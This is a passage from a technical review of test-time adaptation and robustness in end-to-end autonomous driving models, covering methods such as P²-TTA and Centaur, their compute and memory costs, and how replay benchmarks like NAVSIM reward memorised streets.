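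In a recorded drive, the observed position works almost like a label because it shows where a good driver went. This no longer holds when the model is driving. If it plans to drift 0.40 metres to the left and the controller follows the plan exactly, the observed position matches the prediction, so the error is zero even though the plan was bad. No update can reduce that error, so the acceptance test would reject every update.

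Real controllers are less exact, so some error would remain, but it would come largely from the tyres, the wind and the controller, not from the choice of path. That error could help the model adapt to ice, where the car doesn't move as planned, but it would be a poor guide to whether the car should have taken that path.

The motion signal also depends on knowing the car's position and heading. Fang and colleagues added random errors in both to UniAD's inputs, along with motion blur. With typical errors of 1 metre and 2 degrees, adaptation recovered 57.5% of the lost path accuracy. With errors of 2 metres and 5 degrees, it recovered only 3.9%. With 4 metres and 10 degrees, it made the path slightly less accurate (−0.3%), though the collision rate still improved.

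Fang and colleagues ran closed-loop tests with five models on ten routes in the Bench2Drive simulator. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. Each group of three figures gives the results for clean images, severe noise, and noise with adaptation.

| Model | Driving score | Routes with a collision, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 / 38.7 / 43.7 | 5 / 7 / 7 |
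| TCP-traj | 54.6 / 52.1 / 56.0 | 6 / 7 / 6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 / 40.6 / 45.3 | 2 / 8 / 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 / 50.0 / 59.3 | 3 / 7 / 4 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 / 68.6 / 74.2 | 2 / 4 / 3 |

Adaptation raised all five driving scores. It also reduced the number of model and route combinations with a collision from 33 to 28 out of 50, compared with 18 when the images were clean. TransFuser++ accounted for three of the five collisions avoided. Where several configurations were available, Fang and colleagues reported the one with the highest score after adaptation, so the reported gains are probably larger than they would be on new routes.

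The method can therefore help in a closed loop, at least over a few simulated routes. The results don't separate the effects of its two signals, so the perception signal may have produced most of the improvement.

### Centaur: reducing disagreement among candidate paths

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) takes the signal for adaptation from the planner itself. Its base model, Hydra-MDP, scores 8,192 possible paths and chooses the highest-scoring one. Centaur selects 100 promising candidates and groups them by direction: sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right. It then computes the entropy, H, of the five groups' shares of the total score.

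If the shares are 5%, 35%, 50%, 5% and 5%, H is 1.16. If they become 2%, 10%, 84%, 2% and 2%, H falls to 0.61. Before each new plan, Centaur averages the gradients of H from the last four frames and takes one gradient step to reduce H. The step changes only the part of the network that scores paths, and the perception layers stay frozen.

The update is meant to correct isolated high scores. At one roundabout, Hydra-MDP chose a path to the left, into oncoming traffic, that scored far higher than similar paths. After the update, the model preferred to go right. But H would fall just as much if the scores concentrated on a wrong direction. In another published example, the original model was already confident in a poor path, and the update did not change its choice.

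On NAVSIM's standard test, Centaur raised the score from 90.3 to 92.6, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. The part of the score that penalises near-collisions rose from 93.9 to 98.0, while progress fell from 86.5 to 85.9. Replacing uncertain plans with preset cautious ones gave an overall score of about 64, because the car hardly moved.

The gain was smaller on the official leaderboard, where Centaur averaged 92.1 over three training runs, compared with 91.3 for an older Hydra-MDP entry that combined three models. The training and test drives also come from the same dataset, so this result is limited evidence of how well Centaur handles unfamiliar conditions.

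Sima and colleagues therefore assembled 229 difficult frames. Centaur gained roughly 18 points overall on this set, but the results varied by situation:

- **Bad weather (39 frames):** The score rose from 35.7 to 60.2. A simpler camera-only model without adaptation scored 62.8.
- **Yielding, for example to pedestrians (11 frames):** The score fell from 71.6 to 59.3.

Eleven frames are too few to show that Centaur makes cars worse at yielding, but a lower score in this situation deserves further testing. The set also favours Centaur somewhat. Sima and colleagues looked for difficult frames by sorting drives by Hydra-MDP's performance, so the unadapted model starts with an unusually poor score.

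The same entropy can also help identify plans that may fail. At the threshold Sima and colleagues chose, it flagged 62.8% of the plans that later scored zero. Their figures imply that it also flagged about a quarter of the other plans, so a system that called for a human driver at every flag would often do so unnecessarily.

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to a driving model built on a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and produces text. The model writes one path using its cameras, one using lidar and one using all its sensors. The method treats the path to which the model assigns the highest probability as correct and trains the model on it. If fog has degraded the cameras but the lidar still works, the method can use the lidar path to train the rest of the model.

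Liao and colleagues argue that ordinary entropy methods work poorly for language models because these models are already highly confident. Choosing the most probable path has a similar weakness, since a model can be most confident in its worst sensor. Liao and colleagues also adapted the model to 32 samples before testing began, rather than continuously on the road.

Another option is to keep the model's weights fixed and change only the path. When Sima and colleagues used a hand-written cost function to adjust UniAD's path, the model's NAVSIM score fell from 83.4 to 75.2, partly because the car made less progress. *DriveTTO* (2026) gives a frozen planner more candidate paths to choose from and scored 40.1 in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, though that score alone doesn't show how much the extra paths helped.

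### Asking a driver when the models disagree

An earlier design used disagreement among several versions of one driving model to decide when to be careful and when to ask for help. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained the versions on human or expert driving. Each version assigns a plan a log-likelihood, which is higher when that version predicts an expert would be more likely to follow the plan.

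Robust imitative planning (RIP) can rank plans by the lowest score each gets from several versions of the driving model. Suppose three versions score one plan −1, −1 and −6, and another −3 each time, where a lower score means the plan is less like expert driving. The first plan has the better average, −2.7 compared with −3, but by this rule RIP chooses the second because its lowest score is higher. The variance among the three scores measures how unfamiliar the situation is. The model's weights don't change, so this part of the design is an alternative to adaptation.

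Filos and colleagues tested RIP in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, training the models in one town and testing them on road layouts that the town lacked. The cautious version of RIP completed more drives without an infraction than a single model of the same kind: 87.5% compared with 70.0% on hills, 87.1% compared with 74.3% on sharp or otherwise unusual turns, and 42% compared with 20% at roundabouts. Caution helped at roundabouts, but it did not make up for the lack of them in training.

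The adaptive version, AdaRIP, gets a plan from an expert when the variance exceeds a threshold. The car follows that plan, stores it as a new example and updates the model's weights. AdaRIP learns from correct answers, unlike P²-TTA and Centaur. Its success rate rose as the expert supplied more demonstrations, though Filos and colleagues acknowledge that it needs many examples and tends to lose earlier skills.

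The expert in these experiments was CARLA's automatic driver, which is always available and responds immediately. A human driver might be reading a message. Filos and colleagues found that disagreement measured four seconds before simulated crashes was a useful warning, but four seconds gives a distracted driver little time to understand an unfamiliar junction and take over.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) revisits this approach. In its simulated test, the route changed and unfamiliar vehicles such as fire engines appeared. An expert model took over more often after the change, which protected the car while it learned. This expert had already been trained on the second route. Engineers would not have such an expert for conditions they did not foresee.

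### Updates that pass on replay and fail in a closed loop

P²-TTA accepts an update if it brings one planned position closer to a recorded one. The best evidence on whether such a test is reliable comes from slower updates, which engineers make between software releases. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) simulated these slower updates by retraining two planners on successive groups of real driving logs. The planners received the positions of surrounding objects, not camera images, and learned from the paths human drivers had taken.

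Li and colleagues compared 12 retrained versions of a planner called PlanTF with the version already in service. Six had a smaller path error on recorded drives, but all 12 scored lower in closed-loop simulation. Judging the updates by path error alone would therefore have meant approving six that made the simulated car drive worse.

The planner also failed in some situations it had previously handled, which the averages did not show. In one run, retraining all the weights fixed 4 scenarios but caused failures in 19 of the 32 that the deployed version had passed. Rehearsing stored examples from earlier groups reduced the damage. With the second planner, Diffusion Planner, one such run scored 0.828 in closed loop, not measurably different from the 0.823 before the update. In the main experiments, no final version was measurably better than the deployed planner in closed loop.

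These updates were far larger than P²-TTA's, with up to 7,820 steps for each group of logs, so the results do not show that P²-TTA makes cars drive worse. They do suggest a better acceptance test, because Li and colleagues compare every update with the deployed version in closed loop and count the new failures, while P²-TTA compares each update only with the previous one, on a single frame. A car could not run dozens of simulated drives between two video frames, but engineers could run them before releasing an update to a fleet.

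*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) reports a similar reversal with openpilot, a driver-assistance system. Of three versions, the one trained only on recorded driving had the smallest path error on recorded data (0.361, compared with 0.369 and 0.394), but it failed in simulation when its outputs controlled the car. The other two were trained in simulators where their outputs affected their next inputs. Both later worked for users on real roads, with their weights fixed.

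Researchers disagree about how well NAVSIM's score predicts closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found a strong correlation, but *Lao Siji* (2026) found only a weak one. Replay may still identify very bad models. In *DriveE2E*'s (2025) tests, the model with the largest path error also drove worst in closed loop.

The one-tenth-scale line-following car in *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* did change its weights while driving. It used an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full pictures, and a penalty pulled its weights back towards their original values. Those values stay fixed, unlike the running average in P²-TTA, so the penalty keeps limiting drift however long the car drives. The reward that guides the updates depends on the result of an action rather than on whether the car moved as predicted. In simulation, the car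 lost reward when it strayed from the centre of the track. A full-size car in traffic would need a reward that also covers pedestrians, other drivers and the rules of the road, and a way to measure it without a human judge.

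## The time and memory that adaptation takes on board

Updating a network takes more time and memory than using it to make a prediction, and a vehicle's computer has to do both while the cameras keep sending images. On a desktop graphics card, methods that update weights by gradient descent took 2.5 to 5 times as long as prediction alone. Under the tightest deadlines, nearly all of them scored lower than the same network without adaptation.

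### The backward pass

A network predicts in a forward pass, in which each layer turns the numbers it receives, called activations, into the input for the next layer. An update also needs a backward pass, which starts from the loss and works back through the layers to find the gradients. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SURGEON*, give the calculations for a simple layer, which multiplies its input A by a weight W:

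output = W × A

gradient for W = A × gradient at the output

gradient for A = W × gradient at the output

Suppose a weight W is 3, its input A is 2 and the gradient at the output is 0.5. The gradient for W is 1, which the system uses to update the weight. The gradient for A is 1.5, which the system passes back to the preceding layer. The backward pass therefore needs two multiplications where the forward pass needed one, and *AdaShadow* (2024) also reports this doubling. Some systems then run a second forward pass so that the current prediction benefits from the update. These systems do about four units of work instead of one before they can output the prediction.

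Changing just a few parameters saves only a modest amount of time, because the gradient has to pass back through every layer between the loss and the earliest adapted one. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) timed a ResNet-50 on batches of 64 photographs. Prediction alone took 38.7 milliseconds (ms). Tent, which changes only normalisation layers, took 97.1 ms, and a method that changes the whole feature extractor took 121.0 ms. ETA ignores unhelpful images when adapting, but it still took 97.7 ms because its code computes gradients for all the images.

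### A memory budget

During adaptation, the computer has to keep many of the layers' activations in memory because it needs them to compute the gradients for the weights. In prediction, it can discard a layer's activations once it has computed the next layer. Ma and colleagues find that stored activations can take up more than 80% of the memory used for adaptation.

Suppose a convolutional network with 50 layers processes images from six cameras. For each camera, every layer produces 256 values at each of 200 × 100 positions, and each value takes 2 bytes. One layer's activations for all six cameras then take 61 megabytes (MB). If every layer uses 3 × 3 filters and each weight also takes 2 bytes, the weights of the whole network take 59 MB.

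- Prediction needs the weights plus the input and output of one layer at a time, about 180 MB.
- Adaptation needs the weights plus the activations of all 50 layers, about 3.1 gigabytes (GB), or 17 times as much.

The total is lower if only the last layers adapt, since nothing before the earliest adapted layer has to be stored.

Teacher-student methods need extra copies of the weights. CoTTA keeps three sets: the student's, the teacher's and the originals it uses for resets. In this example the two additional sets add only 118 MB, so the added time matters more than the added memory. When CoTICA's teacher averages its predictions over 14 altered copies of an image, that alone takes roughly 14 forward passes.

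Batch size affects memory much more. *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023), which introduced ROID, measured 6.36 GB of graphics memory for Tent on a vision transformer with batches of 64. Processing one image at a time and adding up the gradients before each update cut this to 0.44 GB, with the same error rate of 53.3%. This works for networks with layer or group normalisation, but not with batch normalisation, which needs the whole batch at once. It also saves less memory in a car, which already processes one moment at a time. A 1,600 × 900 frame from a car's camera also has about 29 times as many pixels as the 224 × 224 photographs that such transformers usually receive.

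### Storing less

A model can save memory by storing the activations of only some layers and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. This leaves the gradients unchanged but makes the update slower. EcoTTA instead freezes the main network and adapts small networks attached to it. Ma and colleagues object that engineers have to train these attached networks on the original data before deployment. MECTA needs no such preparation, but it relies on batch normalisation and so doesn't suit most transformers.

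SURGEON, their own method, works with both kinds of network and discards part of each layer's activations. It rates a layer's importance, I, by multiplying two scores. One is higher for layers with large gradients, and the other is higher for layers whose activations take up little space. The share it discards is

1 − I / (highest I of any layer)

so the most important layer keeps everything, and a layer half as important loses half. The system stores the surviving values plus one bit per original value to record which ones survived. If it discards 75% of a layer's 16-bit values, it needs an average of 4 + 1 = 5 bits per original value instead of 16. At that rate, the 3.1 GB in the example would fall to about 1 GB.

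SURGEON saves memory but takes extra time, because it needs an additional forward and backward pass to rate the layers. Ma and colleagues tested it on image classification and on ACDC's real street scenes, and report lower memory use and better accuracy than the methods they compared it with. Their memory figures count only the stored activations, so a vehicle computer would need more memory than they report.

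### When late answers count

Standard tests present each new image only after the previous update has finished. Sreeram and colleagues designed Tempora to measure how well adaptation works without that pause. It covers three kinds of deployment, each with its own score.

**Hard deadlines.** Batches arrive at a fixed rate, as they would from surveillance cameras. When the system is free, it takes the latest batch and drops any others that arrived while it was busy.

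score = share of batches processed × accuracy on those batches

If batches arrive as fast as the unadapted network can process them, ETA processes only 41.0% of them. Its accuracy on these is 45.6%, and multiplying the two gives a score of 18.7%. Recomputing the normalisation averages is less accurate, at 31.7%, but it processes 97.2% of the batches and so scores 30.8%. SAR processes 20.6%, so even with perfect accuracy it would score only 20.6%.

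**Delayed predictions.** Every batch gets an answer, but the answer loses value while the user waits, for example for a phone to label photographs.

value = 1 / [1 + extra delay / (T − normal time)]

T is the total waiting time at which an answer loses half its value. With a normal time of 39.9 ms and T set to 50 ms, ETA's extra delay of about 58 ms leaves each answer with 15% of its value. ETA's accuracy of 48.4% therefore becomes a score of 7.2%.

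Some systems, such as a drone inspecting crops on one battery, may have a fixed budget of extra computing time for adaptation. When the budget runs out, the weights freeze and the network keeps predicting. With a budget of one second, the adaptation method ETA could adapt to 18 of 781 batches. After that, its accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Sreeram and colleagues call this third failure harmful adaptation. It occurred because most of the gradient methods had discarded the stored normalisation averages, and a few batches were not enough to replace them. When ETA kept the original averages, its score on brightened images rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. This failure is therefore avoidable, but it shows that stopping adaptation halfway can be worse than never starting.

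The table gives the scores for hard deadlines on ImageNet-C, averaged over 15 kinds of image corruption. "Full load" means that batches arrive as fast as the unadapted network can process them. In the last two columns, the time between batches is two and four times as long.

| Method | Time per batch | No deadline | Full load | Twice the time | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
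| NEO | 38.8 ms | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Recomputed averages | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 30.8% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 16.6% | 34.9% | 42.9% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 48.4% | 18.7% | 39.2% | 48.4% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 11.5% | 23.9% | 48.9% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 44.1% | 7.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% |

NEO needs no gradients. It keeps a running average of the features that reach the network's final layer and subtracts that average from each new batch of features.

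CMF was the most accurate method without a deadline, ranking first for 10 of the 15 corruptions. In 240 tests with deadlines, it ranked first in 29 and did worse than no adaptation in 79. ETA ranked first in 103 of those tests, although it never ranked first without a deadline. The pattern was similar for a vision transformer, where NEO ranked first in 81 of 225 tests with deadlines but never without one. SPA, the most accurate method on that network, took six times as long as prediction alone.

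These tests used shuffled photographs, a single run and mostly an RTX 4080, a desktop graphics card. The exact order of methods will be different on a car's computer. Rankings also changed with the time limit on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer that lacks a powerful graphics processor and has less well optimised code for computing gradients. Recomputing averages was quick but did badly on the ordered driving images of CLAD-C.

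### Thirty frames a second

A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 ms to process each frame. Fang and colleagues report that P²-TTA, which adjusts a driving model's normalisation layers after each frame, takes an average of 47.2 ms (standard deviation 18.3 ms) to adapt UniAD. They measured this on data-centre A800 processors, and it doesn't include the time UniAD needs to plan. At 54 kilometres an hour, a car travels 0.7 metres in 47 ms.

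The delay did not matter in their nuScenes tests, because the labelled frames are half a second apart and playback pauses until the model finishes. The other five models they timed adapted faster, averaging between 8.0 and 17.7 ms. But DiffusionDrive's standard deviation, 18.4 ms, was larger than its average of 16.4 ms. Times can't be negative, so some updates must have taken far longer than average. An engineer has to plan for the slowest updates, and their duration can't be worked out from an average and a standard deviation.

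A car could update its model less often. Suppose a driving model needs 20 ms to plan and an average of 47.2 ms to adapt, and the computer can spread an update over the gaps between plans. Each 33.3 ms frame then leaves 13.3 ms for adapting, so an average update finishes within four frames, and an update one standard deviation slower finishes within five.

Fewer updates mean a slower response to a change in the weather. On recorded drives with severe image noise, P²-TTA recovered none of UniAD's lost path accuracy in the first five frames of a scene. It recovered 17% in frames 6 to 10 and 27% in frames 26 to 35. If a car that enters fog also needs about 30 updates to get most of the benefit, the delay depends on the update rate as follows:

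| Update rate | Time for 30 updates | Distance at 54 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 1 second | 15 metres |
| Every fourth frame | 4 seconds | 60 metres |
| Twice a second, as on nuScenes | 15 seconds | 225 metres |
| Every ten seconds | 5 minutes | 4.5 kilometres |

The first two rows are probably optimistic, because frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical. The model learns less from 30 of them than from 30 frames spread over 15 seconds.

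Alternatively, one copy of the model can drive while a second copy learns and periodically passes its weights to the first. Wild Visual Navigation does this with a small network, which reloads its weights every five seconds. With the A800 timings, 30 updates take 1.4 seconds and the handover may add up to five more, so the response would come after 1.4 to 6.4 seconds. On a computer five times slower, it would come after 7 to 12 seconds, in which the car would travel 106 to 181 metres.

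In this arrangement, the driving copy never misses a frame, provided that the second copy doesn't slow it down. Sreeram and colleagues criticise an earlier timed test by Alfarra and colleagues for assuming there is no slowdown. On a small onboard computer, both copies compete for the same processor and memory.

### Measurements on small computers

Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025), in *BoTTA*, tested adaptation on a Raspberry Pi 4B and a Jetson Orin Nano. They argue that such devices should adapt occasionally, on a small stored set of images, and keep their weights frozen in between. On the Raspberry Pi, adapting to 512 images with the SHOT method multiplied accuracy by 2.25 and raised peak memory by only 8%. One of their two test sets has images of 32 × 32 pixels, so the 8% figure is a poor guide to memory use with full camera frames.

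Danilowski and colleagues found that many recent methods do badly at occasional adaptation when the stored set is small or lacks some of the categories that appear later. This would matter on the road. A car that adapts to fog on a motorway may store hundreds of images without pedestrians, then drive into a town where it needs to detect them.

TinyTTA, a method for very small processors, was left out because it only works on networks that can give an answer partway through their layers. Saving memory does not guarantee speed. *AdaShadow* timed EcoTTA, a memory-saving method, on a Jetson NX and found the delay unsatisfactory.

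Forward-only methods avoid the backward pass but find good changes by trial and error, which can take many forward passes. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025) compares two of them on a vision transformer. FOA needed 691 billion arithmetic operations and 382 ms per image. The paper's own method, ELaTTA, needed 17 billion operations, 42 ms and 696 MB of memory. It searches for only a few coefficients in a compressed description of the network's features. SAR, which uses gradients, was slightly faster than ELaTTA, so avoiding the backward pass doesn't always save time. ELaTTA is also too slow to process every frame from a camera running at 30 frames per second, which produces one about every 33 ms.

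ELaTTA restarts its search for each image, so errors cannot build up across images. *LeanTTA* (2025) also keeps nothing between inputs and needs no backward pass. It is designed for quantised models, which store numbers with fewer bits to fit on small devices.

The table lists the hardware on which researchers have run some of the adaptive methods.

| Method | What changes | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
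| Liquid networks | Hidden state only | Jetson TX2, on a drone |
| Neural-Fly | 12 coefficients | Onboard computer of a drone |
| Wild Visual Navigation | A small network on frozen features | Jetson Orin, on a walking robot |
| SHOT | Most of an image classifier | Raspberry Pi 4B, on stored images |
| EcoTTA | Small added networks | Jetson NX, timing test |
| CD-Buffer | Channels and added layers of a detector | Workstation graphics card |
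| P²-TTA | Normalisation layers of a driving model | A800 data-centre processors |

The first three have already worked on moving machines. Neural-Fly and Wild Visual Navigation change weights only in a small part at the end of a larger frozen system, so they need no backward pass through a large network. A car could probably run the same kind of update today, as well as a correction that needs little computation, such as NEO's. For a detector or a whole driving model, the evidence comes from much more powerful computers, and CD-Buffer slowed its detector sharply even on a workstation.

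## Convolutional and transformer driving models with fixed weights

Engineers can also prepare a driving model for unfamiliar conditions before release and then keep its weights fixed. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained several such models on summer daylight drives in the countryside, then tested them in towns, at night, and in other seasons and weather. A small convolutional network completed 40% of the unfamiliar drives, and a transformer of similar size completed 57%. With features from a large pretrained image network, the transformer completed 84% to 89%. No published study seems to have compared a fixed-weight model with an adaptive one under the same conditions.

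### Changing one condition at a time

The tests ran in closed loop in VISTA, a simulator that builds photorealistic scenes from recordings of real drives and redraws the view as the simulated car moves. Mallak and Maalouf describe each environment by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They count how many factors differ from the training drives. For a model trained on dry rural roads with cars on summer days, driving the same roads at night changes one factor, while driving in a town at night with animals changes three.

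The main training set contained 14 drives of that rural kind. A simple fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer each learned to reproduce the recorded driving commands from single camera images. In other versions, the same small transformer received features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2 instead of raw pixels. These large networks were pretrained on very big image collections, and CLIP and BLIP-2 also on text. Their weights stayed frozen.

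A drive succeeded if the car completed 200 simulator steps without crashing, leaving the road or being stopped early for another reason. At 30 steps a second, 200 steps take less than seven seconds, so even a 90% success rate means about one failure per minute of driving.

| Model | Familiar conditions | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Mean, unfamiliar | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
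| Fully connected | – | – | – | – | 36.9% | – |
| Convolutional | 100% | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 40.4% | about 7 ms |
| Transformer | 100% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 57.2% | 16.8 ms |
| Recurrent convolutional, 16 frames | 59.0% | 54.0% | 45.3% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 17.3 ms |
| Transformer, 16 frames | 61.0% | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% | 49.2% | about 17 ms |
| Transformer with DINO | – | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
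| Transformer with CLIP | – | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 | 100% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 2,355 ms |

Nearly all of the convolutional network's performance loss came from a single change. The plain transformer lost 37 points with the first change and another 14 over the next two.

### Towns, darkness and combinations

On average across the models, moving from countryside to town lowered success by 31%, as did moving from day to night. Changing the season from summer to spring lowered it by 15%, changing it to autumn or adding animals by about 10% each, and adding rain by only 7%.

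Driving in a town at night reduced performance by 29%, less than either change alone, whereas adding the two effects would give a 62% reduction. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore some of the edges that darkness hides.

The BLIP-2 model's results are harder to explain that way. It succeeded in 60.6% of drives in a dry town by day, but in 84.8% at night and 80.7% in rain. VISTA builds its scenes from separate recordings, so the rainy street may be wider or straighter than the dry one, which is a more likely reason for the higher success rate than the rain itself. If so, the experiment doesn't fully isolate its five factors.

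The choice of environments also explains why the BLIP-2 model did slightly better with three changes than with one. Its one-change average covers five environments, including the dry town by day, which is not among the three environments in the three-change average.

Some combinations of changes appeared to reduce performance by far more than the sum of their separate effects. Performance fell by 81% when conditions changed from spring to summer and from day to night. This probably reflects a weaker model as well as a harder combination. Only a model trained in spring can be tested on that change, and the spring model that Mallak and Maalouf describe was a small transformer trained on five drives, without pretrained features. The figure for towns at night comes from models trained in summer, which included the strongest ones.

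### Architecture, pretraining, data and memory

Robust driving models often combine a newer architecture, a pretrained image network, more varied training data and a memory of past frames, so it is hard to tell which of these improved robustness.

When both were trained on the same 14 drives without pretraining, the transformer beat the convolutional network by 16.8 points. This is good evidence for the transformer in this task, but it took 2.4 times as long per image, and a larger convolutional network given the same time might have closed part of the gap. In CD-Buffer's rain tests, however, a transformer detector did much worse than a convolutional one.

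Adding frozen pretrained features to the same small transformer raised its score by 26.8 to 31.3 points, the largest gain in the study. Some of that gain could come from size, because the features come from a much larger network, but a network that large would probably overfit if trained on 14 drives alone.

At the measured speeds, none of the three pretrained networks computes features fast enough for a camera running at 30 frames a second. BLIP-2 takes 2.4 seconds per frame, during which a car at 54 kilometres an hour travels about 35 metres. Its high score presumably depends on the simulator pausing until each output is ready. DINO scored only 4.5 points lower and is nearly fast enough.

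In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) kept the planner fixed and changed only the pretrained image network. Networks pretrained without labels, including DINOv2, transferred better to a new city than those pretrained on ImageNet's human labels, which lost much of their performance, especially where driving conventions differed.

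Pretraining does not guarantee good transfer, however. In *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models to plan paths. One model trained in Boston had a path error of 0.15 metres there and 1.13 metres in Singapore. These models were trained on far more images than the 14 drives in VISTA provided, but fine-tuning on one city may have specialised them to that city.

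Some of the researchers who developed the liquid-network drones also used frozen features in *Flex* (Chahine, Quach and colleagues, 2024). They trained small policies to fly a simulated drone to a coloured ball named in a text instruction. A frozen vision-language network computes features for each patch of the camera image separately, so the policy gets information about both what an object is and where it is. The policy then flew a real drone to new objects, such as a star and a cardboard figure, on an urban campus.

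*Flex* compares transformer, convolutional and fully connected policies but not liquid ones, so it cannot show whether liquid dynamics still help once the visual features are good. Its real drone relied on a base station over Wi-Fi and received just over one command a second, while the 2023 liquid networks ran on board. Alaa Maalouf co-wrote both *Flex* and the VISTA study, so the two papers' agreement about frozen features is not independent evidence.

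Mallak and Maalouf report that the success rate rose by 11.8 points, from 45.4% to 57.2%, when they increased the training set from 5 drives to 14. But the smaller set came from spring and the larger one from summer. When both sets came from summer, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. A model trained on a single autumn drive reached 51.5%, higher than the model trained on five spring drives.

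The snow-trained model had a 98% success rate when one factor changed, but this result probably reflects only one kind of change, the replacement of cars with animals. Among the environments for which the paper lists results, no other differs from the snowy training road by a single factor. Across all unfamiliar environments, the snow-trained model scored 50.9%, slightly below the summer-trained model.

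There is better evidence for training on mixed conditions. When Mallak and Maalouf added rural night drives to the BLIP-2 model's training, its success in the dry town by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%. Adding drives from that town raised its success there in rain from 78.7% to 93.1%. Success on the original rural road fell only from 100% to 98.9%. In *Flex*, policies trained only on a red ball flew to the red ball whatever the instruction. Adding a blue ball to the training greatly improved their response to new objects.

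*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) tested whether more varied training data helps when the amount is held equal. A model that predicts how traffic scenes develop was trained on 63,000 scenarios from either one dataset or two. Its "surprise" score on scenes from Miami and Austin was 16.5% lower with two datasets. Even training on 200,000 scenarios from a single dataset gave a worse result than the mixture. The score measures how well the model predicts traffic, and better prediction does not necessarily lead to better driving.

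Models that received 16 frames, covering about one second, did worse than the single-frame transformer. But they completed only about 60% of drives even on the familiar road, so something had gone wrong in their training, and the result is weak evidence against memory. The recurrent convolutional network beat its single-frame counterpart in unfamiliar conditions, by 47.0% to 40.4%. Memory clearly helped walking robots in RMA and LocoFormer, where the controller's hidden state could track changes in load or friction, which are hard to judge from a single image.

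### Streets the model already knows

Poh, Rösch and Stiller found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) that 89.6% of test scenes in NAVSIM, the replay benchmark used to test Centaur and P²-TTA, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. A model can therefore score well on NAVSIM by memorising streets from its training data.

To measure this effect, they divided the four cities in the data into separate training and test areas. They trained one version of each model on the original data and another on the new training areas, then scored both on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither had trained on those scenes, but the first had often trained on other drives through the same places.

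| Model | Original training data | Separate areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | −3.4 |
| Model without sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.5 |

The model without sensors receives only the car's own motion as input, so it can't recognise a street. Its drop of 1.5 points roughly measures how much the different training data matter for reasons other than recognising streets.

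DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The versions trained on the original data also drew roads that no camera could see almost as accurately as visible ones. The share of DiffusionDrive's plans that scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6% on the separate areas.

Löwens and colleagues had earlier reached the opposite conclusion when they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and found no drop in its score on a test that partly redraws scenes from positions off the recorded path. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point elsewhere. The model without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so recognising streets does not explain the whole drop. Both findings may be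 correct, since the models and test scenes differ. How much memorising streets helps in a closed loop is still unknown.

Tests that move a model to another city avoid this problem, but their results are difficult to compare. *RoCA* (2025) adds a probabilistic module to a driving model. On the move from Boston to Singapore, it lowered SparseDrive's path error from 0.544 to 0.492 metres, or about 10%. P²-TTA's gains on the same move, 15% and 5% in two Singapore districts, started from much larger errors, so the percentages don't show which method is better. *RoCA* also more than halved another base model's collision rate in Singapore without any adaptation there.

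Other methods adapt a model to a new city before it drives there. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), policies trained in Singapore learned to drive in Boston and Pittsburgh from a reward instead of human examples, and clearly outperformed the unadapted policies. Cui and colleagues use unlabelled data from the new city to repair the layers that seem to cause the error. They find those layers by replacing a layer's activations in a Singapore scene with those from a similar Boston scene and measuring how far the planned path moves.

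The paper reports a margin of error of 0.6 metres for these measurements, but the formula it cites gives about 2.7 metres with the same figures, more than the whole range of the results. The formula is conservative, so the true margin is probably smaller, but the choice of layers is less certain than the paper suggests. The repaired models still had the smallest gap between cities in all six main comparisons with other adaptation methods.

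### German streets and unsteady steering

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five planners in closed-loop simulation. The planners receive a map and the positions of other road users instead of camera images, so the tests exclude perception problems. The learned planners were trained on nuPlan, a dataset from the United States and Singapore. The new test has 1,182 scenarios recorded by drones in San Francisco and four German cities, with many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan.

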